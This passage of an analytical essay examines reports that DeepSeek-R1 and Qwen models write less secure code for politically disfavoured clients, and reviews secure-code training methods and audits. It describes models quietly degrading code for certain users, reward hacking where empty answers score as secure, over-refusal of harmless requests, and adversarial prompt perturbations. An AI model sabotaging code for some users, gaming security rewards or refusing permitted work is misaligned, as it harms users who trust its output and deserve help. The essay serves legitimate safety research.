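CrowdStrike also tested a smaller 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's answers. The company reports that the findings largely carried over and that the smaller model's biases were often more extreme. If the same clients stood out in both models, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but CrowdStrike again gives no figures to check.

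### A failed replication

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce the result and could not. Kroiz describes four attempts in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its prominent triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five runs each. The second replaced the judge's five-point scale with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection. The triggers made no noticeable difference in either attempt.

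The third attempt tested whether R1 got worse at programming in general. It solved the problems normally, even when the prompt was more blatantly hostile to the Party than CrowdStrike's. On one set of problems, it started to refuse only when the prompt said the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". In the fourth attempt, Kroiz and Singh added the triggers to 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a later version of Meta's benchmark, and again saw no noticeable difference.

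Kroiz and Singh warn that the failure may come from their approach. CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and neither of them has a background in security, which may have affected their instructions to the judge. Their baseline was also completely different from CrowdStrike's, with 85% of R1's answers vulnerable when the prompt contained no trigger. One reader of the post suspected false alarms but, after looking through the answers, concluded that the code really was that insecure. So their tasks must have been much harder than CrowdStrike's, or their standard of judgement much stricter.

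The first attempt was also too small. With 100 answers per client, a rise from 19% to 27.2% would be 1.4 standard errors and would usually go unnoticed. The fourth had a better chance of detecting that rise, which would be about 2.3 standard errors if every version ran on all 282 prompts. Together the attempts are some evidence against a large effect, but they can't rule out one of the size CrowdStrike reported.

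### Tests of other Chinese models

In May 2026, the American government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 with similar prompts. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130% when the client was a US government agency. The score rose by 20% or less for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, stayed flat for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

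Booz Allen's report partly conflicts with the R1 result rather than replicating it. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* notes that R1 wrote its most secure code in CrowdStrike's tests for American clients. Booz Allen's headline percentages also look unreliable, because they come without margins of error and, according to the report's technical appendix, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score, spread over five models and many conditions. The appendix also states that the Chinese models refused every request aimed at China, but its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%. Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban these models, but acknowledges that it has no proof the flaws are intentional.

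*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a better test, which appeared in October 2026. The company Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder write one BaxBench application, a web service that stores users' secrets, 190 times for each client. Hirundo then attacked the running programs with BaxBench's exploits, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. According to an outside summary, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), 70% of the programs for a US defence contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, similar to the Tibet result. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral clients.

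Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If all 190 programs per client were new, that choice doesn't inflate the gap on this task, but the average gap over all tasks is probably smaller. One reported gap is also a comparison with a Chinese contractor and the other a comparison with neutral clients, which makes a chance result more likely.

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its political alignment, after which neither gap was statistically significant. Luria presents this as the first proof that the problem is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already run R1's weights directly, so only the removal is new. The result suggests that political training caused the gaps, but the experiment needs a control copy given the same amount of unrelated training. In another comparison, the altered model still wrote significantly more exploitable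 code for the US contractor than for neutral clients. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, and the outside summary found no independent replication by 1 November.

### Political training, hostile text or chance

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment instead. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things and to behave badly when they appear. This explanation uses the term somewhat loosely, because the known cases of emergent misalignment begin with training on bad answers such as sabotaged code, whereas political training presumably consists of refusals and approved opinions.

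R1 could also have learned the association in pretraining. Most text about the Islamic State is hostile in any language, and a model trained on mostly negative text about a client may write worse code for it. This would fit CrowdStrike's data, where the largest effect was for the Islamic State, a group that Western models also refuse to help. Those refusals make it hard to check whether their code for the group would be just as bad, though testing base models or models with refusals removed could help. Another idea in the *Washington Post* article, that code from regions like Tibet is of lower quality, seems less likely to matter much here, since a typical code file doesn't show where its client is based.

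R1 wrote its most secure code for clients described as "based in the USA". This counts against a Slashdot reader's suggestion that R1 may be distracted by reasoning about whether an irrelevant detail matters, because an American location is as irrelevant to the code as the politically sensitive details are.

Testing code from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, could help separate these explanations. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and found that V3 censored only about 13% of its answers. Part of that difference arises because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censors, but the result suggests that R1's own training added much of the censorship. If V3's code were still worse for Tibet by as much as R1's, the cause would more likely be something the two models share, such as pretraining. Chance remains a good explanation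 for the Tibet figure on its own.

### Political rules as a kind of harmlessness training

Training a model to avoid politically forbidden subjects resembles harmlessness training in form, so R1 could be evidence that such training can damage code when a prompt touches on a forbidden subject. R1 can't show how often this happens or which kind of training causes it, because DeepSeek's data and methods are unknown. For Western models, the comparable clients would be legitimate ones whose work is close to what the models' rules forbid, such as a gun shop or a company that tests networks by attacking them.

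Most programming requests do not mention a politically sensitive client, and without one R1's code was about as secure as the Western model's. Hirundo's experiment offers a little direct evidence about ordinary code. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that, on ten other programming tasks, the version without political alignment produced working programs and exploitable programs about as often as the original.

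## What training aimed directly at secure code achieves

Harmlessness training seldom shows a model a vulnerable program next to a repaired one. Training on such pairs raises the share of code that passes a security scan much more than ordinary instruction tuning does. But several of the models trained this way write working code less often, and the early reports showed only part of this problem because they measured security and functionality on different tasks.

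### SafeCoder: training on the tokens that differ

In 2024, He and colleagues introduced SafeCoder, which adds security examples to ordinary instruction tuning. They searched 145 million changes to public GitHub projects for vulnerability fixes, and keyword filters left about 150,000 candidates. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of these, and the team kept a change only if CodeQL detected the flaw before the change but not after it. After cleaning, 465 pairs of programs remained, and an earlier hand-checked collection brought the total to 1,268. Each pair comes with a request that describes what both programs do.

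In one pair, the request is for a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a method of encryption. The secure version contains this line:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

The vulnerable version asks for 1,024 bits, which is too short to be safe, and is otherwise identical. If a model simply imitated the secure program, most of the training signal would concern the import statement, the function name and other things that both versions share. SafeCoder therefore compares the two programs and builds a mask *m*, which is 1 for each token that differs and 0 elsewhere. For the secure program, it minimises

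$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)$$

and for the vulnerable one

$$L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t \log\big(1 - P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)\big)$$

The first loss makes the secure tokens more likely, and the second makes the vulnerable ones less likely. Nothing else in the program affects either loss. Suppose 2048 is the secure token and 1024 the vulnerable one, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The losses are then about 1.20 and 0.92. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses fall to about 0.11 and 0.05.

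The security examples are mixed with ordinary instruction data. Each training step draws an example from the combined set and applies the loss that fits it. He et al. compared the resulting models with models tuned the same way but without security data, using the same 60 scenarios they had used for base models. They then tested four of the models on types of weakness absent from the security data.

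| Model | Secure rate: ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder | HumanEval: ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder | Untrained weaknesses: ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% | – | – |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
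| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% | 57.7% | 67.4% |

Training with SafeCoder raised the secure rate on the main scenarios by an average of 26 percentage points, about four times as much as ordinary tuning had added to the base models. HumanEval scores fell slightly for all six models. Olmo 3's instruction mix has about 70 times as many safety prompts as SafeCoder has security pairs, so if harmlessness training leaves code insecure, the reason is unlikely to be too little data.

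The form of the training signal also affects how often the code is secure. Removing the masks lowered the secure rate by 12 points for StarCoder-1B and 11 points for Phi-2. Removing the loss on vulnerable code lowered it by 5 and 12 points, respectively. Both the masks and this loss require pairs of programs that do the same job and differ only in their security, which harmlessness data rarely contains.

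Only Mistral-7B improved much on weaknesses that the training didn't cover, and the average gain on them was under two points. If practice in avoiding some vulnerabilities hardly helps a model avoid others, it would be surprising if practice in refusing to write malware helped more. But this comparison may understate the effect of harmlessness training, because masked training is designed to adjust only a few tokens in particular situations, while the hope is that harmlessness training changes something more general. All these models are also small and old.

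### ProSec: learning from the model's own mistakes

Real repairs of vulnerable code are scarce, so *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) had models produce the vulnerable code. Only about 0.7% of the ordinary programming requests in a standard dataset led to code that a static analyser flagged, so the team had Claude 3.5 Haiku combine such requests with situations in which a given weakness tends to occur. For cross-site scripting, for example, the task has to involve a web page. The new requests led to 25 times as much flagged code.

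The model being trained answers each request several times. When the analyser flags an answer, the model receives the code and a description of the flaw and tries to fix it. If the fixed code passes the analyser, it becomes the chosen response *y*_c, and the flagged code becomes the rejected response *y*_r. The model could often repair a flaw it had just written, which is another sign that models have learned more about security than their code shows.

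ProSec then uses a form of preference training that needs no reward model. For each pair, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a response and the vertical bars denote its length in tokens. Dividing by length keeps a fix from losing merely because it is longer. The constant β sets how strongly differences count, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should win.

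A model trained only on such pairs may start to add defences everywhere. For example, it might apply a function that cleans text for web pages in a program that only prints to a terminal. Xu and colleagues prevent this by adding pairs with the preference reversed. For the original, harmless request, the ordinary code is the chosen response and the security fix is the rejected one.

These reversed pairs were needed to preserve the model's ability to solve ordinary programming tasks. Before training, 40.8% of one model's code was vulnerable on a subset of the security test, and it solved 42.8% of the ordinary tasks. Training with only a tenth of the reversed pairs cut the vulnerable share to 5.9%, but the model then solved just 15.3% of the ordinary tasks. With seven tenths of the pairs, 25.6% of its code was vulnerable and it solved 45.1% of the ordinary tasks.

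In the main results, the share of vulnerable code fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. Training the same models on SafeCoder's examples reduced it only to 44.7% and 40.3%. The test uses prompts from Meta's CyberSecEval, but the training pairs appear to depend on the same static analyser that scores the test, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the patterns that analyser flags.

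### Rewards that deleted code cannot earn

Reinforcement learning lets a model try out its own solutions, so a model rewarded for avoiding vulnerabilities can do so most easily by writing no code. SecCoderX, a method that Wu, Du and colleagues published in February 2026, is largely designed to address this problem. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether code contains a given weakness. It finds 81% of flawed programs, and about four in ten of its alarms are false, roughly matching GPT-4.1's accuracy. They also generated 24,000 programming tasks that tend to produce code with one of 24 weaknesses.

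For each task, they compare the new answer with the one the model gave before training. Let *v* be 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Let ℓ be 1 if the new code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if its length changed by more than that. Let *a*, between 0 and 1, measure how similar the two programs are in structure. With one point for correct formatting, the reward is

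$$r = 1 + v + \ell + v\,\ell\,(1 + a)$$

A secure answer of about the right length with a structural similarity of 0.8 scores 7.6. A vulnerable answer of the right length scores 2. An empty answer passes the judge, but with no structural similarity it scores −3, so deleting the code scores lower than leaving the flaw in.

This reward doesn't measure whether the code works, because writing tests for 24,000 tasks would be expensive. It relies on similarity to the model's earlier answer, on the assumption that similar code will work about as well. If the earlier answer was wrong, the reward gives the model no incentive to correct it. The judge also misses nearly a fifth of flawed programs, which then receive the full security reward.

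*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRCode, which rewards individual tokens because a single score for a whole program doesn't show which lines raised or lowered it. A teacher model marks the tokens that implement a defence, and each gets a small bonus. If the program still has a vulnerability, a penalty is spread over all its tokens. SRCode applies the idea behind SafeCoder's mask to reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote working, secure code for 38.5% of CWEval's C and C++ tasks when trained with the bonuses, compared with 30.8% when trained without them. Those scores correspond to 20 and 16 of the 52 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

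A security reward can also be used to choose between finished answers. *SecCodePRM* (2026) ranks 20 candidate programs with a reward model for code security. On CWEval, the top-ranked programs were more often functional, and more often both functional and secure, than those ranked highest by the code model's own probabilities.

Developers could use such rewards in general post-training, but Tülu 3's judge, Olmo 3's filter for coding data and OpenAI's published safety reward do not score code security. A general judge might still score the safer of two programs higher if it detected the difference. Quan and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with an overall reward but no token bonuses or earlier security tuning. The secure rate on one analyser-scored benchmark rose from 75.9% to 84.5%, but the model solved one fewer task on the C and C++ test. Such a reward may therefore favour code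 that looks secure, at least when the training tasks concern security. Commercial developers mostly do not disclose what they reward.

### When the tests also run the code

Three later teams tested SafeCoder on tasks that check whether code is secure and whether it works, and two of them also tested ProSec. The table compares each model before and after training. The CWEval figures depend on whether the code works, but CyberSecEval's secure rate does not. The CWEval figures are comparable only within a row, because Wu and colleagues give partial credit for passing some of the functional tests, Liu and colleagues used only Python, and the figures from Quan and colleagues are for C and C++.

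| Method | Tested by | Starting model | Secure rate, CyberSecEval | Working and secure, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | Quan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% → 70.8% | 28.9% → 19.2% |
| SafeCoder | Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 67.9% | 32.9% → 16.0% |
| SafeCoder | Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.9% → 74.4% | 48.0% → 20.0% |
| ProSec | Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 69.3% | 32.9% → 25.0% |
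| ProSec | Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.9% → 75.5% | 48.0% → 56.0% |
| SecCoderX | Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 69.4% | 32.9% → 34.3% |
| SRCode | Quan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% → 74.8% | 28.9% → 38.5% |

The secure rate rose in all seven rows, by 6 to 13 points, but the share of code that both worked and was secure fell in four of them. Wu and colleagues call this the functionality–security paradox.

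The teams have an obvious interest in the outcome, though. Both methods tested by their own developers improved the combined score, while rivals' methods lowered it in four of five cases. SafeCoder is also at a disadvantage, because He and colleagues designed it for turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one and state that it doesn't cover models that are already tuned. The later teams applied it to tuned Qwen models. Liu and colleagues found that their SafeCoder version gave an appropriate answer to only 23% of the harmless questions in one benchmark, which they blame on excessive refusals. But their judge counts irrelevant replies along with refusals. The training probably damaged the model rather than making it cautious, because its score on an extended version of HumanEval also fell from 79.9% to 48.8%, and those problems give no reason to refuse.

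SecCoderX's gains are modest when the score measures whether code works as well as whether it is secure. Averaged over three models, this combined score rose by 4.4 points on CyberSecEval, where a language model judges whether the code works, and by 1.5 points on CWEval, where tests run the code to check.

In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues published *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit of SafeCoder and two other methods. SVEN, SafeCoder's predecessor, steers a model with a learned prefix. PromSec leaves GPT-3.5 Turbo unchanged and repeatedly repairs its code and rewrites the prompt. The team first tested small changes to the prompts. When they reversed the security advice in a comment, for example to "disable input validation", SafeCoder's secure rate fell from 89.0% to 80.6%, and SVEN's fell 13 points from 93.7%. This test is harsh, since the changed comment is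 practically an instruction to write insecure code. A fairer test rewrote comments as a beginner's informal questions. This lowered SafeCoder's rate by about 3 points and SVEN's by 9, so some of what SVEN had learned depended on how the request was phrased.

The share of PromSec's code rated secure rose under every change, including from 88% to 98% when the team inserted useless code into several functions. Tessa and colleagues suspected that the scanner was passing superficial fixes, so they ran all three methods on 67 Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security.

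| Method | CodeQL finds no flaw | Passes the function and security tests | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

PromSec failed one task, completing a function that handles a web request, because its code called a method that the request object doesn't have and crashed at once. CodeQL, a second analyser and GPT-4o all rated the code secure. Another task required a function that creates a private key. PromSec wrote a script that creates a strong 2,048-bit RSA key but never defined the function, so the tests couldn't call it. A programmer could fix that in a minute, so the pass rate understates how useful this code is.

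The audit doesn't show that security training broke the code, because the team did not run the models without that training on the same tasks, and models as weak as CodeLlama-7B fail many tests anyway. The team's figures also contradict each other, since 10.2% of SafeCoder's answers reportedly passed every check, including the unit tests, but only 3.0% passed the unit tests.

### Secure code and refusals in one training run

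PurpCode, from Liu and colleagues, trains a model both to write secure code and to refuse malicious requests. The model first learns to reason about written rules. If a user asks for code to load a YAML file, for example, the reasoning should include that the ordinary loader is unsafe and name the safe one. The team fine-tunes the model only on reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer. They then apply reinforcement learning, using about 78,000 prompts that tend to produce vulnerable code, 8,000 malicious requests, 46,000 ordinary programming tasks and 11,000 questions about security.

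On the code-security prompts, secure code receives a reward of 1, vulnerable code 0 and a refusal without code 0.8. The team chose a partial reward for refusals because some of these prompts should be refused, and because models had learned that an answer without code always counts as "secure". A model's average reward for attempting a task equals its probability of writing secure code, so refusing gives a higher average reward whenever that probability is below 0.8. The ordinary tasks and security questions discourage unnecessary refusals, and they seem to have worked. On a set of harmless requests with alarming keywords, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure answers without a refusal rose from 83.9% to 97.3%.

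PurpCode's security gains also spread further across programming languages than SafeCoder's. The team concentrated on Python, but the 32-billion-parameter model's secure rate on CyberSecEval also rose from 56.4% to 66.1% in C and from 48.5% to 83.0% in Java. This doesn't contradict SafeCoder's result, because the gains transferred to other languages rather than to new kinds of weakness. Tests that ran the code found much smaller gains. On CWEval's Python tasks, the share of working, secure answers rose from 48% to 52% for the smaller model and from 40% to 48% for the larger one. These percentages are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, in which case the gains would be one task for the smaller model and two for the larger.

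Liu and colleagues gave every model the same system prompt, which forbade both help with attacks and vulnerable code. Before the study's training, the models followed the first instruction almost perfectly but often broke the second. The 14-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 99.1% of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, but only 39.6% of its code was secure on CodeLMSec, a benchmark of prompts chosen to bring out vulnerabilities. For the larger model, the figures were 98.0% and 29.2%. Whatever taught the models to refuse help with attacks did not also teach them to write secure code.

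Code security and refusal of harmful requests can also move in opposite directions. After ProSec's training, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote more secure code on all four of the team's code-security tests, but its share of safe answers to the attack requests fell from 99.1% to 82.5%. One explanation is that ProSec rewards only answers that contain code, which could make the model less likely to refuse. On a separate set of hostile conversations, the share of safe answers was 96.1% before training and 96.7% after. Still, if one disposition controlled both properties, training that strengthened secure coding should not have weakened refusals.

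PurpCode itself can't show whether learning to refuse improves code, because its experiments compare training stages, and each stage contains both kinds of data. Between the stages, code security rose a lot while refusals barely changed, as they were already near the maximum. (The smaller model's share of safe answers to attack requests slipped from 99.1% to 96.2%. Liu and colleagues put this down to randomness, which is plausible as a difference between training runs, since the larger model improved slightly.)

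The missing experiment would repeat Liu and colleagues' training with the malicious requests but without the code-security prompts, then test the resulting model on CWEval and BaxBench. This would take only a small change to the existing experiment, because they have released their data and training code. A second run without either kind of data would serve as the control. The starting model should still help with many attacks, because Qwen already refuses so often that there is almost no room for improvement.
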